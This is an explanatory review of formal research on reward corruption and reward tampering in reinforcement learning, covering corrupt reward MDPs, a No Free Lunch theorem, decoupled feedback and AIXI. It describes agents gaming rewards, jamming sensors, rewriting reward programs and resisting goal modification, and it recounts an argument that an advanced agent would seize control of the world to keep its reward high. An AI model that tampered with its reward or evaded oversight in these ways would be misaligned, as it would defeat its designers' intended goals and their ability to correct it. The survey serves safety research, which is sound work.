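# Corrupted reward channels, causal incentive analysis and boxed agents: formal work on reward tampering, 2017–2021

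## Reward maximisers and the question of tampering

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called reward. Designers try to set the reward so that a high total means the agent has done the task they had in mind. Reward tampering happens when the agent instead gets a high total by interfering with whatever produces the signal. Between 2017 and 2021, a small group of researchers, mostly at DeepMind, the Australian National University and the University of Oxford, studied mathematically when a reward maximiser has an incentive to tamper and how to build one that has no such incentive. A 2022 argument builds on this work to conclude that advanced agents would intervene in their own reward.

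### A cleaning robot as a decision process

A robot has the job of keeping a house clean. The *state* of the house at any moment consists of the positions of the robot, the dirt and any obstacles. When the robot takes an *action*, such as rolling forward or switching on its brush, the house enters a new state. The new state can also depend on chance, for example if a child walks in with muddy shoes. After each step the robot receives a *reward*, such as the fraction of the floor that is clean (between 0 and 1). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the robot can meet. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward.

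The standard mathematical form of this set-up is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s), which gives the reward for being in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) note that the model also assumes that time comes in steps, that the agent can choose its actions freely, and that the transition probabilities stay the same over time. They accept these assumptions as a fair description of agents in the world, but question the further assumption that a designer can attach a reward to each state so that the agent with the most reward has also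 done the job.

### Intended and observed reward

Cleanliness is hard to measure. In practice, a camera or dirt sensor supplies data, a program turns the data into a number, and the owner may occasionally correct the program. Together these make up the *reward process*. The *observed reward* is the number this process produces, which the robot receives and maximises. The *intended reward* is the number it would produce if it measured what the designers want. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call this the true reward in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017).

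"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum. If, for illustration, cleaning earns an average of 0.8 per step and the broken sensor reads 1, then a thousand steps in the shower yield an observed total of 1,000, against 800 for cleaning. The intended total for the shower is close to zero, because the house stays dirty. A learner that picks the larger observed total will end up in the shower, and a better learner will get there sooner. More experience doesn't help. Ordinary methods cope with random noise in the reward because it averages out over many visits, but the broken sensor reads 1 on every visit to the shower.

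### Corruption, gaming, tampering and wireheading

*Reward corruption* is any difference between observed and intended reward, whatever its cause. If sunlight on the tiles makes a dirty floor look clean to the camera, the reward is corrupt even though the robot did nothing to cause it.

*Gaming* exploits a badly written reward function without changing it. If the program rewards the robot for each gram of dirt it picks up, the robot can empty its bin onto the carpet and clean up the same dirt again. The sensor and the program both work as built, but they reward the wrong thing. In a well-known real case, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets over and over, while losing every race.

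*Reward tampering* is corruption that the agent causes by inappropriately influencing the reward process. Everitt and colleagues divide it into two types. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the feedback that updates that program. For example, the robot overwrites its scoring program or avoids the owner who would have corrected it. The closest real example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, which a capable agent could in principle use to set its own score. In *input tampering*, the agent changes the information that the reward function receives, as when the robot hangs a picture of a clean floor in front of the camera. Both types require the agent to be able to affect the reward process, so the problem arises when it acts in the same environment that computes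 its reward.

The older, looser term *wireheading* comes from experiments in which rats with an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre pressed a button to stimulate it and forgot to eat and sleep. Applied to machines, it means that an agent seizes control of its own reward signal, but writers differ on which methods count. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess agent that modifies its sensors so that they always report the maximum. Everitt and colleagues (2021) use the word for tampering with the reward program or its output.

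The meaning of "reward hacking" has also drifted. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a post about the 2019 version of the tampering paper, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter use the term for both gaming and tampering. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) likewise treats wireheading as a kind of reward hacking, but distinguishes it from other kinds because the remedies differ. A designer can fix a badly written reward function by writing a better one, but this doesn't protect against an agent that manipulates the measurement. That requires an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal.

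The two central papers classify sources of wrong reward differently. In 2017 Everitt and colleagues grouped them all under one heading and gave four examples. The table compares that heading with the 2021 definition of tampering, using the same examples.

| Example from 2017 | Reward corruption (2017)? | Reward tampering (2021)? |
|---|---|---|
| A racing boat circles for points | Yes | No; the agent games a function that it leaves alone |
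| A house robot short-circuits its reward sensor in the shower | Yes | Yes; the robot's own action breaks the sensor |
| An agent hijacks its reward channel | Yes | Yes |
| An agent that infers its goal from a person's behaviour misreads that behaviour | Yes | No, unless the agent brought the misreading about |

The definitions differ because the two papers address different questions. The 2017 paper examines how well an agent can do when some of its reward readings are false, and for that purpose the cause of a false reading hardly matters. The 2021 paper examines which designs leave an agent with no motive to interfere, so it considers only things the agent can influence. It acknowledges that this narrower definition has a limitation, since an agent that never tampers may still circle the lagoon if its reward function is badly designed.

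Even the narrower line between gaming and tampering is a little blurred. The introduction to the 2021 paper excludes gaming from tampering, yet a later section describes input tampering as a type of gaming in which false input fools the reward function. The line also depends on what the designer counts as the reward process, because the states and actions of a standard MDP don't identify which objects belong to it. For example, some people suspect that social media recommendation algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes". If they do, and if the algorithms' task is to serve useful content, Everitt and colleagues count this as tampering that already happens.

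### Instrumental goals and AIXI

In this work, an agent has a motive, or *instrumental goal*, to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would raise its observed reward. The cleaning robot would collect more reward if it never rained, but it has no instrumental goal to stop the rain because it can't. It also has none to switch on the radio, which it can do, because that wouldn't increase its reward. It does have an instrumental goal to charge its battery and, if it can reach its dirt sensor, to jam it. The definition concerns only cause and effect, and doesn't attribute feelings or conscious plans to the robot. An instrumental goal starts to matter once the agent is capable enough to make use of it. The idea comes from earlier writing on advanced AI, notably *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argued among other things that almost all such systems would protect their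 goals from modification.

Much of the early discussion concerned AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. In each cycle, AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating what it has seen so far, and gives a program of length ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight and simpler explanations count for more. It then takes the action with the highest total future reward, on a weighted average over these programs. No real computer can run AIXI. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper bound on a formal measure of intelligence. The boxed agent of 2020 is a variant of AIXI.

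### The question as it stood in 2016

According to the discussion site LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied AIXI-like agents with a "delusion box" that let them alter their own inputs. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) gave the fullest version of the informal argument in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. That hypothesis is true, so it will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. If some course of action would then let AIXI take over the world and keep its reward at the maximum, AIXI would find it and carry it out.

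Hutter had earlier doubted part of this. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he expected that sufficiently intelligent agents might manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. But he thought AIXI would probably resist hacking directly into its own reward feedback, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because the hack was unlikely to help it survive. In 2012 he still judged such hacking unlikely, because it would end in death and so in little reward over the long run. The later argument avoids this objection by supposing that the agent first neutralises anyone who could stop it and gives up no future reward. The disagreement therefore depends on what the agent can do and what happens to it afterwards, and a verbal argument can make assumptions about both without anyone noticing.

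*AIXIjs* (2017), software for experimenting with agents of this type, includes a grid world in which one tile lets the agent replace all its rewards with a number of about 10^16. This demonstration does not settle the question either, because the programmer put the tile there and made it give more reward than playing by the rules.

By 2016 there was one partial model of reward tampering that included a remedy. In it, Everitt and Hutter described an agent that treats its reward as evidence about a hidden true utility function, which gives the value that the person in charge would assign to each state. They proved that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so they added a constraint. For each state, the agent predicts both the reward it will observe and the reward that the true utility function would give, and it may take only those actions after which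 the two predictions agree.

Suppose their chess agent can receive 1, 0 or −1 and does not yet know which positions are good. If it jams its sensor at 1, it is certain that it will observe a 1, but it assigns only a one-in-three chance to the true value being 1. Because these probabilities differ, the rule forbids the action. They proved that, for the actions the rule allows, the agent's valuation depends on the states it expects to reach and no longer on the reward it expects to see.

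This was a real but limited result. It covered only a single action followed by a single reward, and it assumed that the sensor reads correctly unless the agent deliberately breaks it, which excludes the case of sunlight on the tiles. It also remained unclear how a designer could reliably supply starting beliefs that make the two predictions agree in ordinary conditions. Other proposals were even harder to judge. Everitt and colleagues later wrote that it had not always been clear what safety property each method provided, or under what assumptions. Many people had argued that a capable reward maximiser would seize its reward, but nobody had a general account of when it would gain by doing so, or under which designs it would gain nothing.

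The main papers that took this up are:

- **2017:** Everitt and colleagues model a reward channel that can be wrong and ask how much an agent loses by relying on it.
- **2019–2021:** Tom Everitt and co-workers develop causal influence diagrams, graphs that help to show which parts of its environment an agent could gain by influencing.
- **2019, final version 2021:** Everitt and colleagues apply the diagrams to reward tampering. Their paper supersedes a 2018 technical report, Everitt and Hutter's *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*.
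- **2020, journal version 2021:** Cohen and colleagues present a boxed agent that maximises reward only within the current episode, first at the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence.
- **2020:** A group at DeepMind proposes decoupled approval, a training method in which the feedback concerns an action other than the one the agent takes, and tries it on trained agents.

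## Modelling a corrupted reward channel

A standard MDP uses a single reward function both as the signal the agent learns from and as the measure of how well it has done. In 2017, Everitt and colleagues separated these roles by adding one function to the model, which let them ask how much an agent loses when it receives only the signal. They found that the loss can be large without further assumptions, and even under some fairly generous ones.

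### The corrupt reward MDP

A *corrupt reward MDP*, or CRMDP, is a tuple ⟨S, A, ℛ, T, Ṙ, C⟩. S, A and T are the states, actions and transition function of an ordinary MDP, and ℛ is a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. Ṙ(s), with a dot, is the intended reward in state s. The new part is the *corruption function* C, which takes a state and an intended reward and returns the reward that the agent receives there. With a hat for observed reward, this gives

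R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

The agent always observes its current state and the reward R̂(s), but never Ṙ(s). Its policy can therefore depend only on past states, actions and observed rewards.

For the robot that short-circuits its sensor in the shower, C turns every intended reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves it unchanged in every other state. In the boat race, the game awarded points for hitting targets and none for progress around the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat that circled in the lagoon scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In the CRMDP, the intended reward depends on the boat's finishing position or time, whichever the designers care about. C raises the observed reward on the lagoon loop, where the intended reward is 0, and leaves the reward unchanged on the rest of the course.

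*Regret* measures the damage. Let G(μ, π) be the total intended reward that policy π can expect over t steps in environment μ. Then

Reg(μ, π) = max_π′ G(μ, π′) − G(μ, π),

where the maximum runs over all policies, including those that suit μ perfectly. The robot that spent a thousand steps in the shower instead of cleaning has a regret of about 800.

The agent does not know which environment it is in, so Everitt and colleagues consider a class ℳ of environments it might face. Its *worst-case regret* is its largest regret in any environment in ℳ. This is a demanding standard, because a policy that does badly in just one environment gets a bad score.

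### The No Free Lunch theorem

Suppose the possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and ℳ contains every intended reward function and every corruption function. Everitt and colleagues prove that for every policy π, every starting state and every number of steps,

Reg(ℳ, π) ≥ ½ · max_π̌ Reg(ℳ, π̌).

In words, even the best policy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst policy. They call this a No Free Lunch theorem, after the theorems of that name that Wolpert and Macready proved for optimisation in 1997. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

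1. **Build the mirror image.** Take any environment μ with intended reward Ṙ and corruption function C. Its mirror image μ⁻ has the same states, actions and transitions, but its intended reward is Ṙ⁻(s) = 1 − Ṙ(s) and its corruption function is C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). Since ℳ contains all such functions, it contains μ⁻.
2. **Compare what the agent receives.** In μ⁻ the observed reward is C⁻_s(1 − Ṙ(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − Ṙ(s))) = C_s(Ṙ(s)), exactly as in μ. Any policy therefore produces the same histories with the same probabilities in both environments.
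3. **Add the intended totals.** Whenever a step is worth r in μ, the same step is worth 1 − r in μ⁻. Over t steps, G(μ, π) + G(μ⁻, π) = t.
4. **Find the best total in the mirror image.** Let b be the highest total that any policy can get in μ, and w the lowest. The policy that gets w in μ gets t − w in μ⁻, and no policy gets more than that there.
5. **Add the regrets.** If π gets g in μ, its regret in μ is b − g. In μ⁻ it gets t − g, so its regret there is (t − w) − (t − g) = g − w. The two regrets sum to b − w, so at least one of them is (b − w)/2 or more.
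6. **Choose the widest gap.** The largest regret that any policy can have in μ is b − w. If μ is the environment in ℳ with the widest gap, b − w is also the highest worst-case regret of any policy, and the theorem follows.

(The formal definition of regret also counts the reward in the starting state, which makes the totals sum to t + 1. The argument is otherwise the same.)

For example, a robot in a house can choose the kitchen or the shower at each of 100 steps. In the *faulty-shower house*, the intended reward is 0.8 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, but the broken sensor reads 1 in the shower. In the *faulty-kitchen house*, the intended reward is 0.2 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, but the sensor turns a kitchen reward of x into 1 − x, so it reads 0.8 in the kitchen. The robot receives 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower in both houses.

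| Policy | Intended total, faulty-shower house | Regret | Intended total, faulty-kitchen house | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the kitchen | 80 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Always in the shower | 0 | 80 | 100 | 0 |
| 50 steps in each | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In each row the totals sum to 100 and the regrets to 80, so no policy can bring its larger regret below 40. The full class also contains a pair of houses with intended rewards of 1 and 0. For that pair the regrets sum to 100, which raises the bound to 50. Dividing the time equally achieves this bound. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar two-state case, in which no policy can do better than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value.

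With more rooms, the robot can do worse than the theorem's factor of one half suggests. If the sensor gives the same reading in each of n rooms, that reading is compatible with n different houses, each with one room worth 1 and the rest worth 0. However the robot spends its t steps, it collects no more than t/n in at least one of these houses. Visiting rooms at random therefore does as well in the worst case as any other strategy, which fits the conclusion of Everitt and colleagues that no agent can outperform a random one without some assumption about the corruption. Avoiding the suspicious shower and baking cakes instead does not help, because the reward for cakes might be the corrupt one.

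Everitt and colleagues do not find the theorem surprising. If every corruption function is possible, the observed reward has no connection with the intended reward, so an agent can't learn its task from it. In practice, designers therefore have to make some assumption about how the two rewards are related.

### The same argument in other settings

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) applies the theorem to machines that infer what a person wants from their behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal if the person plans badly enough in the right way, so the bound of half the maximum regret carries over. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not identify the goal, because someone who competently pursues a goal behaves exactly like someone who always chooses the worst means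 to the opposite goal, and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

A related result concerns language models that train on rewards from an automatic checker. The checker accepts some wrong answers, and a developer may want a monitor that identifies them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that no monitor is guaranteed to do this. For any answer that the checker accepts, some assignment of "right" and "wrong" fits the records that the monitor can learn from and makes its verdict on that answer mistaken with probability at least one half. This holds even if the monitor has the information that some accepted answers are wrong. It may still be possible to reduce the number of wrong answers that the checker accepts without identifying each one.

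*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) turns the mirror-image argument into a game with two buttons, one of which earns a point. A scorekeeper reports the results correctly for four rounds, and then the reports flip. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started to lie, and the reports are identical in both cases. One independently verified result can settle which happened, but only because the rules specify that a scorekeeper who starts lying lies in every later round. The extra data helps here because it is combined with an assumption about the corruption.

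Even then, the agent has to use the data. Nik Khah gave language models the verified result and asked for a one-letter verdict, with no room for written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, identified the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest scorekeeper a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed.

### Assumptions that limit the corruption

To avoid the theorem's conclusion, Everitt and colleagues first assume *limited reward corruption*. The designers know that the observed reward is correct in certain safe states, such as those where the agent is back in the lab. They also know that at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt, but not which ones. The assumption rules out all corruption when q = 0, and rules out nothing when there are no safe states and q equals the number of states.

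This assumption removes the exact mirror images that the proof relies on. Wherever the sensor works in a house, it is inverted in the mirror image. If a house has more than 2q rooms and at most q of them are corrupt, then more than q rooms are corrupt in its mirror image, which exceeds the limit. A single safe room is also enough to exclude the mirror image.

Even with a limit of one corrupt room, the robot in the two-room house can't tell whether the false reading is the 1 in the shower or the 0.8 in the kitchen. If the designers can certify the kitchen as safe, the robot can count on 0.8 there and loses at most 0.2 per step by staying.

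Everitt and colleagues reject the natural assumption that the observed reward is never off by more than some small amount, because all their examples violate it. In both the lagoon and shower examples, the observed reward is high but the intended reward is about zero.

They then assume an *easy environment*, which has three properties:

- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. This excludes traps, such as a staircase that the robot can fall down but not climb.
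- In every state the agent has an action that keeps it there. This excludes tasks in which it can earn reward only by moving around.
- High intended rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the risky states have an intended reward below δ. At least half of them must therefore be worth 1/2 or more, and, in an example from the conference version by Everitt and colleagues, at least a third must be worth 2/3 or more.

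The third property excludes needle-in-a-haystack problems, in which every state has a true reward of 0 except one, and that state is corrupt, so its observed reward is also 0. No agent could be blamed for missing it. Everitt and colleagues admit that real tasks rarely let an agent stay where it is and keep collecting reward. They assume this mainly to strengthen their negative result, since the difficulty of exploring can't explain an agent's failure in an easy environment. They also avoid assuming high rewards in the safe states, because an agent could then just stay in one of them.

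### Reward as evidence

Everitt and colleagues test whether an agent can cope under these conditions if it treats its reward as evidence about the intended reward instead of as the thing to maximise. Everitt and Hutter's 2016 agent already worked on this principle. The test uses two idealised agents. Both start with a *prior*, a probability for each environment in the class, and update these probabilities as they observe states and rewards. The *RL agent* chooses the policy with the highest expected observed reward. The *CR agent* (for "corrupt reward") chooses the policy with the highest expected intended reward, so it avoids states that it has learned are probably corrupt and worth little. Computing either agent exactly is usually infeasible, but common learning methods such as Q-learning approach the RL agent in simple settings.

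Theorem 16 of the paper shows that both can fail almost completely. For any number n of risky states from two upwards, and any limit q of at least 2, there is a class of environments that satisfies both assumptions and in which the regret of each agent, averaged over time, tends to

1 − 1/n.

The highest possible reward is 1 per step, so with a thousand risky states the agents can lose up to 0.999 per step, even if only two of those states are corrupt.

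The proof works by swapping states. In an example with five risky rooms, A to E, the robot reads rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 respectively. It can reach any room in one step and stay there.

| Room | Reading | Intended reward if all sensors work | Intended reward if A and E are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
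| E | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The RL agent explores the rooms and settles in E, which has the highest reading. A CR agent whose prior favours working sensors does the same, because E then has the highest expected intended reward. If A and E are corrupt, both agents earn 0.2 per step for ever, while the optimal policy for that house would earn 1 per step in A. The difference is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5.

A more suspicious prior only changes which house the CR agent fails in. Suppose the agent distrusts readings of 1 and settles in D instead. The class also contains a house with the same five readings in which D is worth 0.2 and A is worth 1. In general, whichever room the agent settles in, there is a house with the same readings where that room has the lowest possible intended reward, 1/n, and the room with the lowest reading has an intended reward of 1. This house has at most two corrupt rooms and at least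 as many high-reward rooms as the original, so it still satisfies both assumptions. If the agent happens to settle in the room with the lowest reading, it fails even without corruption, because that room is worth what it reads and a better one is available.

For the CR agent, the theorem requires a prior under which, in some environment, one state has a strictly higher expected intended reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. This ensures that the agent settles in that state. The condition is weak, since almost all priors meet it in any non-trivial class, except for some highly uniform priors. The RL agent needs no such condition, because the proof uses environments in which only one state has an observed reward of 1.

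The CR agent fails because further experience does not change the relative probabilities of the competing explanations. By Bayes' rule, the ratio between the probabilities of two environments changes only when the observations are more likely in one than in the other. The house with working sensors and the house with A and E corrupt produce exactly the same readings. If the prior makes working sensors a hundred times more likely, they are still a hundred times more likely after a million visits to room E.

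The result concerns the worst case and does not imply that CR agents usually do badly. By definition, a CR agent does as well as possible on average if its prior is right, and in the house with working sensors it earns 1 per step. The worst case matters mainly because corrupt states and attractive states tend to coincide. The lagoon and the shower both attracted the agent because their readings were too high.

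The difficulty also extends beyond these two agents. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *REALab* that any Bayesian method of this kind needs a rule for how likely each observed signal is, given the intended reward. The designer has to choose this rule in advance because there are no data on intended rewards to learn it from. If the rule is wrong, the agent may exploit the difference between the inferred and intended rewards. A designer who knew the exact relation between the observed signal and the intended reward could use it to construct an uncorrupted reward function, which would remove the problem.

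The problem arises partly because the robot can learn about the reward in room E only by reading its sensor there, so nothing contradicts a false high reading. Everitt and colleagues propose giving the agent feedback about states other than the one it is in. They also propose having it choose at random among good options.

A stronger assumption about what corruption looks like can also help. In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) assume that the designer can supply a distance between states, that the intended rewards of two states never differ by more than this distance, and that every corrupt state breaks this rule more badly than any sound state does. Their algorithm ranks states by how badly they break the rule, then marks them as corrupt, starting with the worst, until no violations remain. They prove that it finds every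 corrupt state, and that the agent can then learn to behave optimally if some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states.

Mancuso and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where tiles closer to a goal were worth more. Two corner tiles were corrupt and gave a reward of 11 instead of the intended 6. An ordinary learner went straight to a corner, and its total intended reward averaged 48. A learner using the detection algorithm reached 64, the same as one that received the intended reward, but needed about 1.8 times as many training episodes. It did equally well in a second grid where the best route ran through corrupt tiles, a case the proof does not cover. The approach depends on having a suitable distance measure, and it would miss a wide area where the false rewards rise and fall gradually.

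### A fixed corruption function

The corruption function in a CRMDP is fixed whatever the agent does, so the agent can enter a corrupt state but can't make a sound state corrupt or rebuild the channel that delivers its reward. Everitt and colleagues ask, as open questions, what happens if the agent can influence the corruption function, as when it builds a delusion box around itself, and what happens if it can be wrong about which state it is in. In a CRMDP the agent always knows its state, so a robot would know where it was even with a picture hanging in front of its camera.

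The model can represent some tampering if the state includes the condition of the sensor. "Kitchen with a working sensor" and "kitchen with a jammed sensor" are then separate states, and jamming the sensor is a move from one to the other. But every room now has a jammed version, so up to half of all states are corrupt, and the assumption that corrupt states are few is no longer plausible.

Kumar and colleagues extended the model to the *corrupt feedback MDP*, which allows feedback other than reward, such as demonstrations, and lets the agent send questions to whoever provides the feedback. The extension keeps a single fixed corruption function. They describe a related limitation of this model. Because its states have no internal structure, it does not show which part of the world produces the feedback, so the designer has to work out by hand what kinds of corruption would be realistic. For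 tampering with the reward function itself, Everitt and colleagues used a different model in 2021, in which the implemented reward function is a variable that the agent's actions can change.

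## Cross-checking rewards and choosing at random

Everitt and colleagues proposed two remedies in 2017. The first is to use feedback about other states, which can sometimes remove the problem of false readings entirely. The second is to choose at random among good options, which only limits the damage but needs no extra information.

### Decoupled feedback

*Decoupled feedback* is feedback about a state or action other than the agent's current one. For example, the robot whose sensor breaks in the shower could ask a person in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower, and the water would not affect the answer.

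To model this, Everitt and colleagues replace the single observed reward function of the CRMDP with a separate one for each state. In state s, the agent receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩, where s′ is a randomly chosen state and R̂_s(s′) is the reading for s′ available in s. If there is no such reading, R̂_s(s′) is the blank symbol #. An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which the reading is blank whenever s′ is not the current state.

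Whether a reading is false now depends on where the agent receives it, not on which state it describes. The assumption of limited corruption is now that all readings the agent receives in safe states are correct and that at most q of the other states can give false ones. The agent still needs such a limit because the No Free Lunch argument also applies here if every state can give the same false readings.

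The paper illustrates the benefit with two states, which can be thought of as rooms. Each room is worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent reads 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. An agent with decoupled feedback gets readings for both rooms while in each room, and both times it reads 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. The table shows which rooms would have to be corrupt to explain these readings.

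| Intended rewards (room 1, room 2) | Corrupt rooms, ordinary feedback | Corrupt rooms, decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Room 2 | Both |
| 0, 1 | None | None |
| 1, 0 | Both | Both |
| 1, 1 | Room 1 | Both |

Both agents can rule out any row that needs two corrupt rooms. This leaves the ordinary agent with three possibilities and the second agent with one, so the second agent knows that room 2 is worth 1 and room 1 is worth 0. It was lucky that the two sets of readings agreed, because if they had differed, it would have known that one room was corrupt but not which.

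### When cross-checking works

Theorem 19 gives a condition under which the agent can learn all the intended rewards even if readings conflict. For every state s′, at least one of these must be true:

- The agent can get a reading for s′ in a safe state.
- The agent can get readings for s′ in more than 2q states.

The proof uses a majority vote. If the agent has a reading for s′ from a safe state, it can trust that reading. If not, it has at least 2q + 1 readings for s′, of which at most q are false. At least q + 1 are therefore correct, and these all agree, so the majority is right. With exactly 2q readings, there could be a tie.

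In the five-room house, q is 2, so readings from all five rooms are enough. Suppose rooms A and E are corrupt and both give a false reading of 1 for room E. Rooms B, C and D give the correct value of 0.2, and the robot accepts that value by three readings to two. In the same way, it learns that room A is worth 1, and moves there.

The agent must also be able to reach every state, so that it can collect the readings. Everitt and colleagues show that a random walk collects them all in an expected time of at most 4D|A|^(2D)|S|³ steps. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the expected number of steps between the two states farthest apart when the agent takes the fastest route. This bound shows that the time is finite, but it is a poor guide to how long learning takes. For a five-by-five grid with five possible moves, it gives about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, vastly more than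 a random walk would need there.

It follows (Theorem 20) that the CR agent, which maximises expected intended reward, has *sublinear* regret under the conditions of Theorem 19. Its total regret may keep growing, but the average per step tends to zero.

The proof compares the CR agent with a policy that first learns the intended rewards by walking at random and then runs UCRL2, an existing learning algorithm. When UCRL2 has correct rewards, its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the combined policy's average regret tends to zero. Suppose the CR agent's regret in one environment kept growing by k per step. Its prior gives that environment a positive probability b, so its expected regret after t steps would be at least about bkt. For large t, this exceeds the combined policy's expected regret. But the CR agent by definition has the lowest expected regret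 of any policy, so its regret can't keep growing at a fixed rate.

### Four ways of learning a reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to ordinary reinforcement learning and three alternatives. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), a person and an agent act in the same environment and share a goal that only the person knows, so the agent has to infer it from the person's actions. An agent can also learn values from stories about what people do and what happens as a result. In one version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, a person occasionally carefully evaluates a situation.

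| Method | Where the agent can learn about a given state | Is the condition met? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Only if there is no corruption at all |
| CIRL | In states from which a few steps lead there | Often not, because there may be 2q such states or fewer |
| Learning from stories | Wherever it can hear a story about that state | Yes, if it can hear stories in enough places |
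| Occasional human evaluation | In a safe state, such as the lab | Yes, if evaluations can cover every state |

The favourable verdicts in the last two rows apply to faults in the agent's senses, and these faults plausibly depend on where the agent is. Human error may not depend on location. If every storyteller overrates cake, the robot will hear the same mistake in every room, and a majority vote will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that biased stories and poor evaluations probably call for other assumptions. They recommend combining several sources of evidence, and note that people learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements.

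### A robot that misreads its owner

The verdict on CIRL bears on a dispute that Everitt and colleagues report from informal conference discussions. Some researchers argued that CIRL agents are not vulnerable to reward corruption, because they use their perceptions only as evidence about the goal and have no incentive to corrupt that evidence. Others argued that these agents are as vulnerable as ordinary ones, because a person's actions are another signal that depends on the reward function and can reach the agent in corrupted form.

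The paper's two-state example shows how such an agent can go wrong. Suppose an owner wants her robot to be either in the hall or in the shower room, and the robot must work out which. It can go to either room by itself, or it can wait. If it waits in the shower room, the owner can push it towards the hall or try to keep it where it is, but either attempt may fail. If it waits in the hall, it stays there whatever she does.

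Whenever the robot waits in the shower room, it sees the owner trying to keep it there, and half the time it ends up in the hall anyway. There are two possible explanations:

- She wants it in the hall. The robot's camera doesn't work properly in the shower room, so it mistakes her pushes towards the hall for attempts to keep it there. Her pushes succeed half the time.
- She wants it in the shower room, and the camera works. Her attempts to keep it there fail half the time.

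The chances depend on an unknown number p. In the transition diagram in the conference version by Everitt and colleagues, a push moves the robot to the hall with probability 1 − p, and an attempt to keep it in the shower room fails with probability 0.5 − p. The first explanation sets p at 0.5 and the second at 0, so under either one the robot moves to the hall exactly half the time. If the robot considers a working camera more likely than a faulty one, it will decide that its owner prefers the shower room and stay there permanently. If she wants it in the hall, its regret is as high as possible.

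The robot could not have used the hall to check its conclusion, because nothing the owner does there has any effect. All its evidence about her preference comes from the shower room, where its camera may be faulty.

The example counts against the first side of the dispute, because the robot ends up in the wrong room without wanting to corrupt its evidence. It doesn't fully support the other side. Everitt and colleagues needed a much more elaborate construction to mislead a CIRL agent than to mislead an ordinary agent, so they suggest that CIRL agents may be less vulnerable. The condition in Theorem 19 is also sufficient but not necessary, so a CIRL agent that fails to meet it may still choose well.

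### Later work on cross-checking

The training method in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) builds most directly on decoupled feedback. Other researchers use repeated readings of the same state. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) considers an attacker who corrupts a minority of a learner's rewards. If the rewards contain no other noise, after enough visits most of the readings for each state and action are correct, and the median gives the right value. This is again a majority vote, but over time instead of over places. The median would not help the robot in the shower, where every reading is false.

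In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), an adversary can reverse up to C of a person's K judgements. C plays a similar role to q, but the learner gets only one judgement of each attempt, so it can't remove the corruption by asking again.

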